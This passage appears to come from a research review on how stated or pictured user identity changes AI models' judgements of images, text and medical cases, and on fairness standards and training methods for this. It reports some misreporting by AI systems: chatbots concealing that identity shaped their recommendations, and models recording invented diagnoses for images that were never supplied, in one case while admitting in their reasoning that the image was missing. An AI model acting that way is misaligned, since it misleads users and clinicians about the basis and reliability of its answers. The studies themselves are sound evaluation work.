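A descriptor's associations can affect an answer independently of the image. In an early study of persona prompts on vision tasks, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues had language models take on personas of different ages, genders and races and describe birds and cars without seeing pictures. The persona affected how well an image classifier could use the descriptions. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) suggests that this happens in text-only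 models because early layers add meaning to the persona's tokens, and attention in the middle layers then uses that meaning to shape the answer.

The same process could explain much of the age study, where responses under the older persona included more language about memory and vulnerability. Ratings fell sharply on erotic pictures but hardly moved on ordinary ones. A general change of threshold would not explain this difference, and a loss of image information would explain it only if the loss mainly affected the erotic pictures.

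## When the answer should stay the same whoever is described

Knowing how a descriptor changes a model's judgement doesn't settle whether it should. Stating that a patient is 80 may help the patient if it makes the model more likely to suspect cancer in a scan. But a woman has reason to complain if the model explains the same scan in simpler terms because the prompt says she is a woman. People who want the answer to stay the same often appeal to counterfactual fairness, a standard researchers developed for decisions such as lending, insurance and policing.

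### The case for identical answers

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, express in symbols the requirement that a decision be the same had the person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that A could take. Ŷ is the model's prediction, A is a protected attribute such as race, X is whatever else the model can observe about the person, and U stands for background factors that nobody observes. The arrow sets A to a given value while U stays as it was.

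The argument for this standard is that people don't choose their race or sex, and that models often learn from records that contain past discrimination. A model trained only for accuracy will reproduce that discrimination. The standard also protects individuals, because a lender could approve the same share of two groups and still turn down some applicants because of their race.

Changing A in this definition also changes everything that A causes. Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. As an invented numerical example, let U be aggressiveness and X = U + A be liking for red, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else.

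| | Group member | Same driver outside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness, U | 2 | 2 |
| Liking for red, X | 3 | 2 |
| Risk predicted from X alone | 3 | 2 |
| Risk predicted from X − A | 2 | 2 |

An insurer that ignores race charges the group member more than a non-member for the same driving, while one that takes race into account charges both the same.

Benchmarks such as AesBiasBench change only the descriptor. The fair insurer would fail this kind of swap test, because changing the attribute A from 1 to 0 while X stays at 3 raises the predicted risk from 2 to 3. The unfair insurer, which ignores A, would pass. A swap test therefore checks only whether the model uses the stated attribute. Kusner and colleagues call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as insufficient.

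For many images, swapping the descriptor in the prompt is a reasonable stand-in for the full counterfactual, which would also change whatever in the image depends on the person described. A photograph of a beach, for example, is the same whatever the viewer's gender. But a medical scan depends on the patient, so the two tests can give different results.

The definition has critics. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who applies it must first choose which counterfactual worlds to compare. It isn't obvious, for example, whether a patient of another race would have had the same childhood, job and doctor. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that the definition is basically equivalent to a much simpler one that requires each group to receive each prediction at the same rate. *Counterfactual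 Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. If Rosenblatt is right, the definition suits diagnosis badly, because a model would have to find every disease equally often in every group, including diseases that are more common in some groups.

### The case for recognising differences

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research too often treats any distinction between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classified 32 as based on treating all groups alike. But some distinctions are correct. The US military draft applies only to men, and a synagogue may consider only Jewish candidates for executive director.

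They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, 1,000 questions call for a distinction between two groups and 1,000 call for equal treatment. If A is the number of correct answers to the first kind, and F is the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group on the second kind, then

DiffAware = A / 1,000

CtxtAware = A / (A + F).

A model that always treated the groups alike would score 0 on DiffAware. A model that singled out a group on every question, and chose the right group whenever there was one, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware.

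Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered DiffAware. After that instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so neither kind of instruction helped the models recognise when a distinction was appropriate.

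The questions are text only and leave out medical reasons for treating groups differently. For image judgements, the most useful part of the argument is its distinction between descriptive questions, which facts can settle, such as how women rate a photograph, and normative questions, which depend on values. Whether a model should take a user's gender into account when she hasn't asked it to is mostly a normative question.

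### Sharpness and a stated viewer's emotion

Suppose a user uploads a slightly blurred photograph of an empty underpass at night and asks, "As a woman, how sharp is this photograph?" The edges are equally blurred for everyone, and software can measure the blur, so the user's gender doesn't justify a different answer. Strict invariance is therefore easier to defend for Li and colleagues' technical-quality task than for their other two.

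Other information could justify a different answer. A viewer's poor eyesight matters if the question is whether that viewer can read a sign in the picture, and a picture that will be printed as a poster should be held to a stricter standard of sharpness. People may still disagree about whether ratings on a scale should vary with the persona. If women on a panel consistently rated the same blurred picture lower than men did, some researchers would want a female persona to reproduce the difference, while others would say that the panel's scores no longer measured sharpness.

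If the user instead asks, "As a woman, what emotion does this photograph evoke?", the answer should change if women and men respond differently to the picture. The best evidence would be ratings of this underpass, or of similar scenes, from enough women and men to separate a real difference from noise. A plausible reason why women might react differently to a dark underpass isn't enough, since for age, the models' shifts were almost unrelated to how real viewers differed.

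Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness*, adopt a similar standard for judgements of text. They hold that a fair model should both avoid stereotypes and agree with ratings by people from the group described. These aims can conflict, because if more women than men report fear at the underpass, an accurate model will give the stereotypical answer.

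Asking for a single answer can also exaggerate a small difference between groups. If 52% of women and 48% of men would choose "fear" and everyone else would choose "calm", a model that gives each group's most common answer will output "fear" for every woman and "calm" for every man. A model that gives the same answer for both groups would hide the difference. Asking for percentages avoids both problems.

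Without ratings from the group, it is harder to decide whether the answer should change. One argument for keeping the default answer is that an unsupported shift is as likely to hurt as to help. A designer who has to choose a picture today might still prefer an informed guess. Others would object even to accurate predictions if a product used them to decide what an individual woman gets to see.

### A user who mentions being a woman

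Now the user writes, "I'm a woman. What emotion does this photograph evoke?" The picture and the question are the same, but she hasn't asked the model to imitate anyone. She already knows how the photograph makes her feel, so she is probably asking about viewers in general, and the answer should stay the same. It could reasonably change if she adds that she wants the picture for a women's refuge. Her purpose would then justify the change, since group ratings matter only when it makes them relevant.

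Most of the evidence on such users comes from text. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each in eight versions that described the user as younger or older, male or female, and US-born or an immigrant. Neither model refused any request. But GPT-4 used significantly more hedging words, such as "might" and "could", with younger men, and the emotional tone of Llama's replies varied more widely between identities. Each model answered each version only once, at a low but non-zero temperature, so some of the variation between individual replies may be random.

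Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, replaced the statement with a photograph of a face. They attached it to requests unrelated to the person, with the note "I've attached my photo". When asked to write stories about an imaginary character, all 20 vision-language models varied the character's job and other traits with the user's apparent gender and race. GPT-4o, for example, tended to write about mechanics for men and nurses for women. The differences were much smaller on multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-5's accuracy differed between male and female users by at most about one question in a hundred, on average.

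Hirota and colleagues argue that a model is stereotyping, rather than harmlessly personalising, when its answers change with the user's face. A face gives no information about the user's knowledge or tastes, so a model that gives men more technical explanations must be inferring expertise from gender. The researchers do allow changes to demographic details, such as giving a story's character the user's gender.

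Their argument works for a lesson on linear algebra, but it goes too far as a general rule, because doctors also infer something unobserved from age or sex when they estimate the risk of a disease. Hirota and colleagues themselves make a similar exception for age, which they left out of their tests because it is reasonable to explain a term more simply to a child.

Recommendations fall between these cases, because users often want them to be personal. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues found that chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations both when users stated their race and when they only hinted at it. When users asked about this influence, the chatbots' replies concealed it. The researchers think a chatbot should tell users when their identity has affected its recommendations. This would let the user in the example reject an adjustment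 she didn't want, but it would leave that task to her and wouldn't make the adjustment accurate.

### A patient's age or race

With a medical image, a descriptor can be evidence about the answer. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100 patients aged 65 and 1 in 1,000 aged 32. A model should combine that starting risk with what the scan shows:

odds of disease after the scan = odds before the scan × likelihood ratio.

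The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the finding is in people with the disease than in people without it.

| What the scan adds | Risk at 65 | Risk at 32 |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Weak sign (ratio 10) | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| Near-conclusive sign (ratio 10,000) | 99.0% | 90.9% |

The older patient's risk is still about nine times the younger one's with the weak sign, but only about 9% higher with the near-conclusive sign. A model that let age outweigh a near-conclusive sign would be wrong, even though age is relevant. Age can also change what a finding means. Some loss of brain volume is normal at 80 but worrying at 32, so a model that ignored age would misread the scan at one of those ages.

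Counterfactual fairness is an awkward standard for diagnosis. Kusner and colleagues argue that if a protected attribute causes people to default on loans, a fair lender shouldn't base its decision even on a perfect prediction of default. The same rule would be perverse in diagnosis, where a correct answer could break it because age contributes to many diseases. The definition avoids this problem if age isn't a protected attribute, but whoever applies it has to choose which attributes are protected.

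Race is more contentious than age. Some diseases are more common in some racial groups, but race often stands in for other things, such as skin tone, ancestry, living conditions or access to a doctor. If a model can use one of these directly, the case for using race is weaker. Recorded disease rates may also be misleading. Kusner and colleagues describe neighbourhoods that have more arrests because they have more police. Similarly, if doctors look for a disease mainly in one group, they will find more of it there. But research that Wang and colleagues cite found that models that ignore group differences can be worse at correcting racial disparities in medicine.

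People who agree about whether age should change a diagnosis can therefore still reasonably disagree about race. To justify changing a diagnosis because of race, one would want disease rates from a population like the patient's, with each group tested equally thoroughly, and proof that stating a patient's race improves diagnoses for patients of that race.

### Diagnoses with no image attached

In *Hearsay*, Vohra told three models that an image was attached when there was none, and asked for a diagnosis. The prompts described the user as 32 or 65, a man or a woman, and white, Black or "brown", which gives 12 combinations. Another version had no descriptor. Vohra ran each version 100 times on each model for each of three missing images (a chest X-ray, a brain scan and a skin mole), for a total of 11,700 requests. The models had to fill in a form, but they could leave the diagnosis blank.

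The table gives the most common diagnosis and how many of the 100 answers named it.

| User and image | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No descriptor, mole | None | Benign mole, 16 |
| White man of 65, mole | Melanoma, 94 | Melanoma, 40 |
| White woman of 65, mole | Melanoma, 5 | Melanoma, 30 |
| Black man of 65, mole | None | Seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth), 58 |
| White man of 32, chest X-ray | None | Collapsed lung, 54 |
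| Black man of 32, chest X-ray | Sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), 43 |  Sarcoidosis, 77 |

GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of user and image. Claude did so for only 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did so. Rephrasing a prompt changed the answers far less than adding a descriptor. But Claude's melanoma result depended on one word. When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times.

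Many of Claude's answers were also inconsistent. In 62 of the 94 melanoma diagnoses, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing, but hospital software that read only the diagnosis field would still have recorded melanoma.

Any diagnosis here is an error, whoever the user is. It is less clear whether it is also an error for the diagnosis to vary between users. Melanoma is more common in older white people, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans. Vohra concludes that the experiment can't distinguish bias in the training data from a correct estimate of how common each disease is.

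The results suggest that at least the most extreme answers were not correct estimates. Most moles are harmless even in white men of 65, and sarcoidosis is rare in every group, so a model relying only on true rates would seldom give a dangerous mole or sarcoidosis as its best guess. The models may instead have learned which patients appear in textbook cases of each disease, which would explain why the differences between groups are in the right direction but much too large. In one answer, Claude filled in the diagnosis field with "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)".

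The experiment can't show how much a descriptor matters when the scan is included. In the calculation above, a missing image leaves only the starting risk, so the descriptor has the most influence it can have. A model that passes this test could still fail when given a clear image, and one that fails it could pass.

### Base rates learned from examples

A model can also learn differences between groups from the prompt. In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet example images with the correct diagnosis, followed by new images to diagnose. The prompts didn't state the patient's group, but the images could reveal it. One set of images showed skin lesions on light or dark skin, and the other showed chest X-rays of men and women.

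Xu and colleagues showed models examples in which disease was more common in one group, and varied how much more common it was. In most cases, the models then diagnosed disease more often in new images of that group. The gap between groups reached about 30 percentage points for skin lesions and about 10 for X-rays. The gap was probably larger for skin lesions because the models recognised skin tone easily but often couldn't tell a patient's sex from an X-ray.

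The predictions should have shown no gap, because disease was equally common in both groups in the test images. Learning a gap from the examples would be sensible if they reflected real disease rates. A hospital could create the same error by accident if it took its examples from whatever images it had. Xu and colleagues recommend matching the disease rates in the examples to those of the patients the model will be used on, within each group as well as overall.

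That precaution may not be enough. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted cancer at similar rates on dark and light skin. With examples that had equal disease rates, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often on dark skin, a difference of about five images out of the 52 tested per skin tone. Gemini's gap was about 20 points without examples, and the balanced examples reduced it modestly.

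### Identity in words and identity in a face

Two studies compared stated identities with photographs. Kamruzzaman and Kim found larger differences with stated identities, but Hirota and colleagues found larger differences with photographs.

Kamruzzaman and Kim asked four open-weight models to predict how a given person would rate the politeness or offensiveness of a text. The prompt either described the rater in words, such as "a Black woman", or showed one of 300 faces. When the prompt used words, the models were much more likely to predict that a Black rater would find a text very offensive or not polite at all. The gaps were smaller when the prompt showed a face, but they didn't disappear.

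Some of the shrinkage could come from misread faces. Llama 3.2 Vision identified only 76% of the Black faces correctly, and LLaVA 79%. Gemma 3 12B identified 99% of them, yet its gaps also shrank, so misreading can't be the whole explanation. The gaps may also have shrunk because a face shows an individual, whereas the words named only a group.

The larger gaps are less clearly bias, though Kamruzzaman and Kim describe them that way. Their prompts make a Black person the rater of the texts, although they sometimes describe the texts as attributed to that person. If Black raters find these texts more offensive, Kamruzzaman and Kim's own standard of fairness requires a gap. Their comparison with human ratings is better evidence. Adding a descriptor or a face rarely improved agreement with raters from the corresponding group and sometimes reduced it.

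Hirota and colleagues compared words and images only in a side experiment. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote stories for users who introduced themselves with sentences such as "Hi! I'm a woman." Its gender bias score was 21.4 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B when given users' photographs. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that either the photographs or the model's training on images might explain the gap. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the sentence instead of the photograph would separate these two explanations.

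The score adds some uncertainty. For each job or other trait in the stories, it is the difference between the number of male and female users who got it, divided by the total. A job that appears in only one story scores 100 even if the model is unbiased, and one that appears in four would score 37.5 on average by chance. Unless Hirota and colleagues removed rare answers, a model that produces more varied characters will seem more biased. This could partly explain the six-point gap between the two models.

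| | Kamruzzaman and Kim | Hirota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Person described | A rater whose opinion the model predicts | The user |
| Task | Rate a text | Write a story |
| Models | The same four for words and faces | One for words, another for photographs |
| When the answer should change | When the groups rate the text differently | Only in demographic details, such as the character's gender |
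| Larger differences | With words | With photographs |

Both results could therefore be right. Naming a group may influence the model more than a photograph does when the model has to predict that group's opinion, while a photograph may have more influence when the user's identity is background information. Neither study asked the model to judge a picture, so it is unclear which result would apply to ratings of beauty or safety.

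### Training a model towards invariance

The penalty that Li and colleagues proposed would discourage any change in a model's answer when the stated identity changes. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply such a penalty selectively in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built 2,582 pairs of text prompts that differ only in a stated race or gender and sorted the pairs into three types.

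| Type | Number of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant: the answers should match | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or a white user |
| Dependent: the answers should differ | 379 | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic: either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

Demir and colleagues start with a common form of reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can be biased. When Demir and colleagues gave theirs the same answer under two versions of a prompt that differed in the user's race or gender, it scored the answer higher for the white user in 69% of comparisons and for the man in 74%. It also gave higher scores to answers that the language model had written for the version of the prompt being scored.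 Ordinary training therefore trained the language model to tailor its answers to the user's identity, even where identity was irrelevant.

Making the model predict similar words for both users didn't solve this. In one example, a white user and a Black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal. The model gave them much of the same general advice, but it also suggested that the Black user try Black-led banks and churches.

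The most successful method compares the two sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x be the woman's prompt and x′ the man's, y and y′ the answers to each, r the reward, and τ a rule that swaps words such as "she" and "he". Training reduces

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where E is an average over many answers. The first term asks whether the man's answers, rewritten for a woman, would score as well as the answers that the woman actually got. If hers average 12 and his rewritten ones average 11, the term is ½. It falls to zero when the two averages are equal. The second term does the same under the man's prompt. Because each comparison uses a single prompt, a reward model that scores everything higher for men can't create a gap by itself.

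Demir and colleagues used this method on a model with 4 billion parameters. Three other language models rated its answers to invariant prompts as more consistent in substance and tone than those from ordinary training, and it remained about as helpful. However, it was still more biased than before the reinforcement learning.

In a further experiment, they also trained on dependent pairs but applied the penalty only to invariant ones. The quality of the dependent answers stayed near its starting level, whereas it fell with ordinary training. The model could therefore keep useful differences while reducing others, though imperfectly. On Wang and colleagues' questions that call for a distinction, it gave fewer correct answers than the ordinarily trained model. In a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, its gap between groups was as large as after ordinary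 training.

The method also depends on which prompts are labelled invariant and which dependent, and Demir and colleagues acknowledge that this involves contestable value judgements. Someone who thinks a doctor should never consider race would sort the medical prompts differently and train a different model.

The experiments use only text. Swapping a stated descriptor would work the same way with a vision-language model, because the image doesn't change, but the reward model would need the image as input to score the answer. Swapping a face is harder, because a rule that swaps words can't turn one user's photograph into another's. As a simpler remedy, Hirota and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by their race, gender, age or appearance. The model's gender bias score in the story task fell only from 27.3 to 25.2.
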